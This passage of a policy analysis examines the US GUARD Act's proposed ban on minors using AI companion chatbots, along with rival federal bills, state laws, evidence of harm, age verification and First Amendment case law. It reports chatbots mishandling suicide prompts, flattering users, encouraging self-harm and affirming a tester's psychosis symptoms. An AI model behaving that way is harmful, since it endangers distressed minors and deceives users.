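Other critics worry that the largest companies will get their products exempted. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found wording in similar bills in several states that limits when the rules for children apply. In Hawaii, for example, they applied only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty"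 that a user was a minor. Some safety advocates argued that this would let a company ignore users who were probably children but had never said so. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to the provisions on different grounds.

This evidence comes from state legislatures and does not show that companies obtained the GUARD Act's amendments. But both complaints concern the federal definition. Exempting general assistants would address much of EFF's objection, but it would also exempt the kind of product that Adam Raine used. The committee added no such exemption, so whether a general assistant counts as an AI companion depends on how it behaves.

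At the committee meeting, Hawley defended the bill as targeted, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. His substitute answers the charge of overbreadth better than that statement does, because it removed most chatbots from the age-verification rule. But it fits less well with the "bright-line rules" he called for when he introduced the bill, as quoted in his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The age limit is clear, but the definition depends on persistence, affection and emotional disclosure, so operators would have to guess which chatbots it covers until regulations or court rulings settled the matter.

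### The bill's progress and its rivals

Support has grown since the bill's introduction. The original text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), lists six senators, and the version the committee reported lists 20. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Blake Moore introduced a House version on the day of the committee vote, according to *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Foushee's office. Senator Katie Britt, a lead sponsor, urged both parties' leaders to help move the bill quickly through the full Senate.

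The bill was placed on the Senate calendar on May 11, 2026, the last action listed on Bill Sponsor. This allows a vote but does not schedule one. If both chambers do not pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Meanwhile, members of Congress have advanced or introduced several alternatives, which rely on duties, parental controls or both:

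- The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relies mainly on parents. It would make AI companies build "family accounts" through which parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).
- The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would put duties on chatbot providers covering child safety, privacy and parents' role. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) dates its release to June 23.
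- The KIDS Act, a package that the House passed on June 29, also imposes duties. Its chatbot provisions, as they left committee, included disclosures, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use and mental health safeguards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.
- The Senate Commerce Committee advanced four bills on August 5 that address addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless."

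One of the four Commerce bills was the Kids Online Safety Act, a broader measure on online platforms. Two others were probably the CHATBOT Act and Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would require chatbots to identify themselves to minors as non-human. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists both as having passed committee by late August. In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a separate bill that combines parental safeguards with bans on encouraging self-harm and on romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

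A federal law could displace many of the 16 chatbot laws that, by Gluck and Fryc's count, 15 states have enacted. The GUARD Act would not affect the enforcement of any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the act is, so it would set a minimum standard. But an operator could argue that the act displaces any law that lets minors use AI companions, because such a law protects them less than a ban does. Adam's Law would probably survive that argument, because the clause does not expressly cancel weaker laws and an operator can obey both laws by keeping minors off AI companions and following California's rules for its other chatbots.

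It is unclear whether the rival bills would override state laws. IAPP describes the House's chatbot provisions as a "federal standard," which could mean either a minimum that states may exceed or a uniform rule that replaces theirs. The summaries of the CHATBOT Act, the SAFE KIDS Act and the Commerce Committee's bills do not resolve the question either. New York's attorney general joined 43 others in opposing the House package, according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, but their opposition does not prove that the package would override state laws.

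The clearest threat to state laws is a broader proposal. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in September would override state AI laws. It is not clear whether the draft exempts child-safety laws.

### New York's ban on companion features

New York has enacted its own ban, which restricts chatbot features rather than minors' access. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S 9051 on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in chatbots' interactions with minors, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is a real person, has emotions or opinions, or has an actual relationship with the child. The law also forbids flattery, sexually explicit material and messages that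 encourage secrecy or unhealthy behavior.

A 15-year-old in New York can therefore still use a chatbot, but not one that has most of the features that make companions appealing. Hochul said minors would lose access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends." Adam's Law still lets a chatbot act as a friend, so New York comes closer than Adam's Law to the GUARD Act's result, without setting an age limit on the whole product.

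*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that operators must offer several methods of age assurance, including at least one that does not rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterward. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, a tenth of the GUARD Act's maximum, and can ask a court to shut a chatbot down. A separate provision in the state budget requires covered platforms to turn AI companions off by default for minors.

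The scope of the New York law has also been disputed. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying memo on an earlier draft, the Business Council of New York State objected that the bill covered homework tools, language-learning applications and customer service bots. Legislators then replaced the draft's term "advanced chatbot" with "AI companion," but the law firm Fox Rothschild describes the final definition as covering AI companions that give ongoing, adaptive responses to users, which could include an encouraging AI tutor.

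The tutor would then have to avoid flattery and personal opinions. "I love how you think" is probably prohibited, "Your second paragraph is the strongest" may be ordinary feedback, and many useful replies fall between the two. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." Operators have about two months between the signing and the effective date to decide where that line is.

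## Should minors be barred from companion chatbots?

The case for barring minors from companion chatbots depends on four claims:

1. Companion chatbots seriously harm minors.
2. Safer design and parental controls cannot prevent enough of that harm.
3. Operators can check users' ages at an acceptable cost.
4. A ban is constitutional.

Courts want evidence of harm before they accept a limit on speech, and a ban is harder to defend if a milder rule would work.

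### Evidence of harm and benefit

Use of AI companions is common among minors, but the figures given to the Senate Judiciary Committee don't measure harm. In written testimony, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media gave the best-known figure, that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions, and said over half used them regularly. His definition covered more than Character.AI and its competitors, because it included ChatGPT whenever a teenager turns to it for emotional support. At the hearing he added that only 37% of parents knew their children used AI, but that number came from a separate 2024 survey about generative AI in general. Mitchell Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the committee that companion apps made up over 40% of the AI apps children use, citing preliminary data from an unpublished manuscript.

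Common Sense Media's researchers, working with a Stanford Medicine lab, posed as teenagers to test chatbots on several platforms. When their prompts clearly referred to suicide or self-harm, Meta AI responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations. This is a serious failure, since every operator knows that chatbots have to handle such conversations. But Torney's testimony does not include the number of conversations, and the researchers chose prompts that would expose failures, so the result does not show how often Meta AI fails in ordinary use.

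A survey of 3,466 US adolescents gives a better picture of ordinary use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the survey, reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often. If these self-reports are accurate, many more families are affected than those who appeared at the Senate hearing. But teenagers may differ in what they count as encouragement.

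Distress and chatbot use are also correlated, but it is hard to tell which comes first. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 pairs of US parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chat about a frustrating school project. The chatbot gave similar advice in both, but in one it said it cared and would always be there, and in the other it said that AI has no feelings. Children who preferred the warm version had more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and peers, than children who preferred the plain version or liked both. The children only read the chats, so the experiment did not test how months of use would affect them.

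Prinstein told senators that research with adolescents "consistently" links AI companionship to greater loneliness, but his only citation for this is an unpublished manuscript whose title refers to young adults.

Studies that follow people over time offer better evidence on whether chatbot use worsens mental health or poor mental health leads to chatbot use, and they do not clearly support a ban. In one study of Chinese adolescents, summarized by Nagata and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Through this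 reduced contact, a one-standard-deviation rise in chatbot engagement was associated with a tiny fall in well-being, about 0.02 standard deviations. In-person contact was measured only at the second survey, so people with less company may have turned to chatbots more, rather than the reverse. The results are also limited by the loss of 63% of the original participants between surveys.

Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not currently point to chatbots directly causing suicidal thoughts and behavior. Outside researchers will struggle to settle the question without the operators' help. Torney (2025) complained in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* that platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty around independent safety testing. Prinstein (2025) asked in *Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein* for a way to link consenting users' chatbot data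 to their health records.

Evidence of benefit is no stronger. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 (3%) volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The same paper describes a 21-day randomized trial with 183 participants, in which word games were more habit-forming than daily chats with an AI companion. Neither result is known to apply to minors, and the Replika reports, like the parents' accounts, cannot establish cause.

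*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users said chatbots gave them comfort, a place to explore their identity, and practice for real relationships, but they also described dependence, neglected schoolwork and chatbots replacing friends. People who post about their chatbot are unlikely to be typical users, so the posts show that these experiences exist but not how often they occur.

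The benefits matter most to teenagers who have no other source of help. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* reports that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year and that 40% of those received no mental health care. For some of them, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. But *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, found stronger evidence for structured therapy chatbots than for companions. A well-drafted ban would have to allow therapy chatbots, and the GUARD Act might not, because its definition depends partly on emotional disclosures.

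The research supports a narrower claim than a ban would require. Some widely used chatbots have sent dangerous messages to minors in distress, and distressed minors seem more drawn to warm chatbots. Nobody has shown that companion chatbots make the average teenager worse off. But a survey of a few hundred people is too small to detect an effect on something as rare as suicide, and an average effect near zero could hide great harm to a few teenagers.

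Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that operators should bear the burden of proof. Prinstein argued that Congress need not wait for long-term studies, because decades of research on adolescent development already point to the risks. Torney observed that nobody would let a drug company sell untested medicines to minors. The comparison is apt, but regulators approve medicines that pass their trials, so it supports testing before release at least as strongly as a permanent ban.

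### Whether safer design could be enough

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, would leave most of these decisions to parents. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* objects that the bill does not let parents consent to a child's use and treats a 13-year-old like a 16-year-old. It argues that companions can tutor or coach minors, or give them a low-pressure way to practice social skills. Under ITIF's alternative, described in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), parents would mark a device once as belonging to a child, and the device would pass that flag to apps. Operators would offer better parental controls and follow rules for conversations about suicide.

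Jane Doe's family is the obvious counterexample to ITIF's approach. The controls she used were on a phone, and ITIF could answer that a control inside the chatbot, such as an alert about self-harm, might have worked. But parents have to know that a chatbot matters before they set up its controls, and the three parents at the hearing did not. ITIF's approach is therefore likely to work best for parents who already know this, and their families need it least.

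Torney's best evidence on chatbot design concerns products whose makers had already tried to make them safer. He said the version of Google's Gemini with teen protections had better guardrails than the adult one, but it congratulated a tester who described symptoms of psychosis, including a belief that she could predict the future. Meta said it had fixed the problems that Common Sense Media reported in August 2025, yet the researchers were still getting harmful replies on September 12. Companion chatbots are meant for long conversations, and Torney said that safeguards weaken in these as the growing history crowds out the safety instructions.

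These tests are more than a year old, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. The tests show that the safeguards of 2025 were inadequate, but not that adequate safeguards are impossible.

Research on users suggests that changing a chatbot's wording might reduce children's attachment to it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, children rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.62 out of 5 on average and to the plain one at 2.83, so wording alone changed how attached they expected to feel. The plain version also scored somewhat lower for helpfulness, 3.88 against 4.29, although the researchers describe the two as similarly helpful. Simply disclosing that a chatbot is artificial looks weaker, because Namvarpour and colleagues found that users who knew this about their companion still felt guilt, obligation and grief toward it.

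Zhang and colleagues point out that risk can build up over months even when no single message is harmful. A filter for dangerous content would miss this kind of risk, but a time limit might address it. California's law sets such a limit, but Ambrose says legislators should avoid time limits and "scapegoating" sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree. Research on sycophancy contradicts ITIF's position. Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced they were right and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict.

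Even some witnesses who wanted urgent action thought safer design could help. Doe compared the safeguards she wanted to seat belts. Prinstein told senators that other countries already require products to be safe for young people by default. Torney wanted minors kept off companion features, but he also asked for safety testing and liability.

The evidence therefore justifies distrust of the companion chatbots offered in 2025, but not the conclusion that minors could never safely use one. Someone who accepts both points might favor barring minors from each product until it passes an independent test. Neither the GUARD Act nor California's law takes this approach.

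### Checking ages

Any ban depends on telling minors from adults. Operators have three main methods, and each one fails differently.

| Method | Accuracy | How a minor might get around it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | High, if the document is genuine and belongs to the user | Borrow a relative's document or verified account | High: can tie a legal name to the chats |
| Face estimation | Off by about three years on average | Have an older person face the camera | Medium: requires a face scan but no name |
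| Device or app-store signal | Depends on the age entered at setup | Use an adult's device or account | Low: the app needs only an age bracket |

In a 2024 evaluation of six algorithms that estimate age from faces, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, found that the most accurate one had an average error of 3.1 years on a set of application photos. An error of that size matters most around age 18, where a user estimated to be 19 may be 16. An operator can require users to look at least 25, for example, but many adults in their early twenties will then have to show a document instead.

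Device signals are the least intrusive method but rely the most on honesty. Prinstein cited data suggesting that 10% to 20% of children under 13 use generative AI on their devices, even though the platforms are supposed to exclude them and their parents use controls or monitoring apps. Those children had got past rules based on a declared age. A signal that a parent sets on the child's own phone should work better than a birth date the child types in, but it doesn't help when the child uses a shared family tablet.

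The main objection is that banning minors requires checking every user's age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that age verification creates a target for hackers, ends anonymity, and shuts out people who avoid identifying themselves, such as undocumented immigrants and survivors of abuse. It adds that periodic re-verification would force operators either to keep sensitive data or to collect it again. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the government-ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor held for reviewing appeals about age.

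The Senate committee's amendments to the GUARD Act address part of this objection. An operator that relies on an earlier check by a bank or app store could learn that a user is an adult without learning who the user is. This addresses the fear of breaches well but does not fully protect anonymity, because users would have to trust every operator not to keep a record linking their account to their name. Such a record would be unusually sensitive, since people tell companion chatbots about their sexuality, illnesses and marriages.

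Age checks are also a drawback of California's approach, because Adam's Law requires operators to determine users' ages or protect everyone as a child. But an adult mistaken for a minor in California still gets a chatbot with time limits, while under the GUARD Act she gets none until she proves her age. EFF complained that the bill as introduced offered no appeal. Because minors can evade age checks, Nagata and colleagues want minimum safety standards, including crisis detection, in addition to any age limit.

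Character.AI has imposed a version of the ban itself. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, and it limited those chats to two hours a day in the meantime. Minors could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making stories and videos. The company used its own age-estimation software and outside verification tools to identify minors.

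This shows that an operator built around companionship could impose such a restriction within a month, but not that the restriction worked. Minors still held accounts a year later, but the policy allowed that. A proper test would require counting the minors who kept chatting while classified as adults, and finding out whether the others gave up companion chatbots or moved to a less careful competitor. The company does not appear to have published either result.

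### The First Amendment

A ban enacted by Congress would face a First Amendment challenge that Character.AI's own policy did not. Courts would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. If it is, and the ban restricts it because of its content, they would normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to use the least restrictive means of achieving its goal.

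Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 ruling in Garcia's lawsuit left open whether the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that it was "at this stage," and the case settled before she returned to the question. Garcia accurately told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the court had rejected the free-speech defense "so far." The judge also accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech. This helps opponents of a ban, because minors also have that right and it does not depend on whether a machine can speak.

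If the output does count as speech, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the biggest obstacle to a ban. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that games are protected speech, that interactivity does not change this, and that a state cannot create a new category of unprotected speech just for children. The Court found California's evidence insufficient because the studies showed a correlation with aggression rather than a cause. Research on companion chatbots has the same limitation. The Court also faulted the law for imposing the state's view of what parents ought to want, and that objection applies to a ban that overrides parental consent.

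Supporters of a ban can distinguish companion chatbots from the video games in *Brown*. A chatbot can respond at any hour to what a child confides in it, which a video game does not do, and nobody testified in *Brown* that a game had discouraged a boy from seeking help. Congress could also present the ban as regulating a product's behavior rather than the ideas it expresses. But the GUARD Act identifies AI companions partly by whether their responses suggest affection or attachment, which looks a lot like a rule about content.

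*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is more helpful to supporters of a ban. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites with a large share of sexual material that is obscene for minors. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny, because minors have no right to see such material and the burden on adults was incidental. The ruling largely answers EFF's objection where a chatbot offers sexual role play that is obscene for minors. It does not extend to a chatbot that comforts a lonely 15-year-old, because minors have a right to hear friendly conversation.

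Lower courts disagree about how far to extend *Paxton*. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who criticize such laws at the technology blog Techdirt, attribute the ruling to *Paxton*. The Supreme Court had already let Mississippi enforce age verification and parental consent while a challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). That order settled little, since Justice Kavanaugh agreed with it but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Both states let minors use social media with a parent's consent, while the GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots even if a parent consented.

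Trial judges have often ruled the other way. In December 2025, one blocked a Texas law requiring age checks in app stores because the state had not shown that it used the least restrictive means (JURIST, *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law*, 2025). Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) notes that he blocked the law although he acknowledged suicides following chatbot conversations. In June 2026, another judge blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent rules but left in place a dashboard for parents to monitor a child's account (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026), which is the kind of measure ITIF favors.

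Courts can also block laws that impose duties on operators. The Colorado law in Bloomberg Government's report only required social media companies to tell minors about health effects, and a judge blocked it. *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors* (Bissell, 2026) describes a ruling against a Virginia law that limited users under 16 to an hour a day by default. California's one-hour limit on chatbot sessions is similar enough to be at some risk. However, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in August 2026 to block the state's limits on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech. A state could argue the same about a chatbot that echoes a teenager's moods, although a chatbot composes new sentences and a feed only ranks existing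 posts.

No court appears to have ruled yet on a law that bars minors from companion chatbots. The closest recent decision on AI output concerns Minnesota's ban on software that generates fake nude images of real people. A judge declined in September 2026 to suspend that law, partly because X.AI had waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Fake nudes injure an identifiable person, so the ruling has little bearing on companion chatbots.

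Under current law, Congress could probably bar minors from chatbots that offer sexual role play. A ban on all AI companions, with no exception for parental consent, would probably fail if courts treat chatbot output as speech and the evidence of harm doesn't change. The narrower ban would have covered much of what Garcia found in her son's messages, but not Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT, which by his father's account were about suicide rather than sex.
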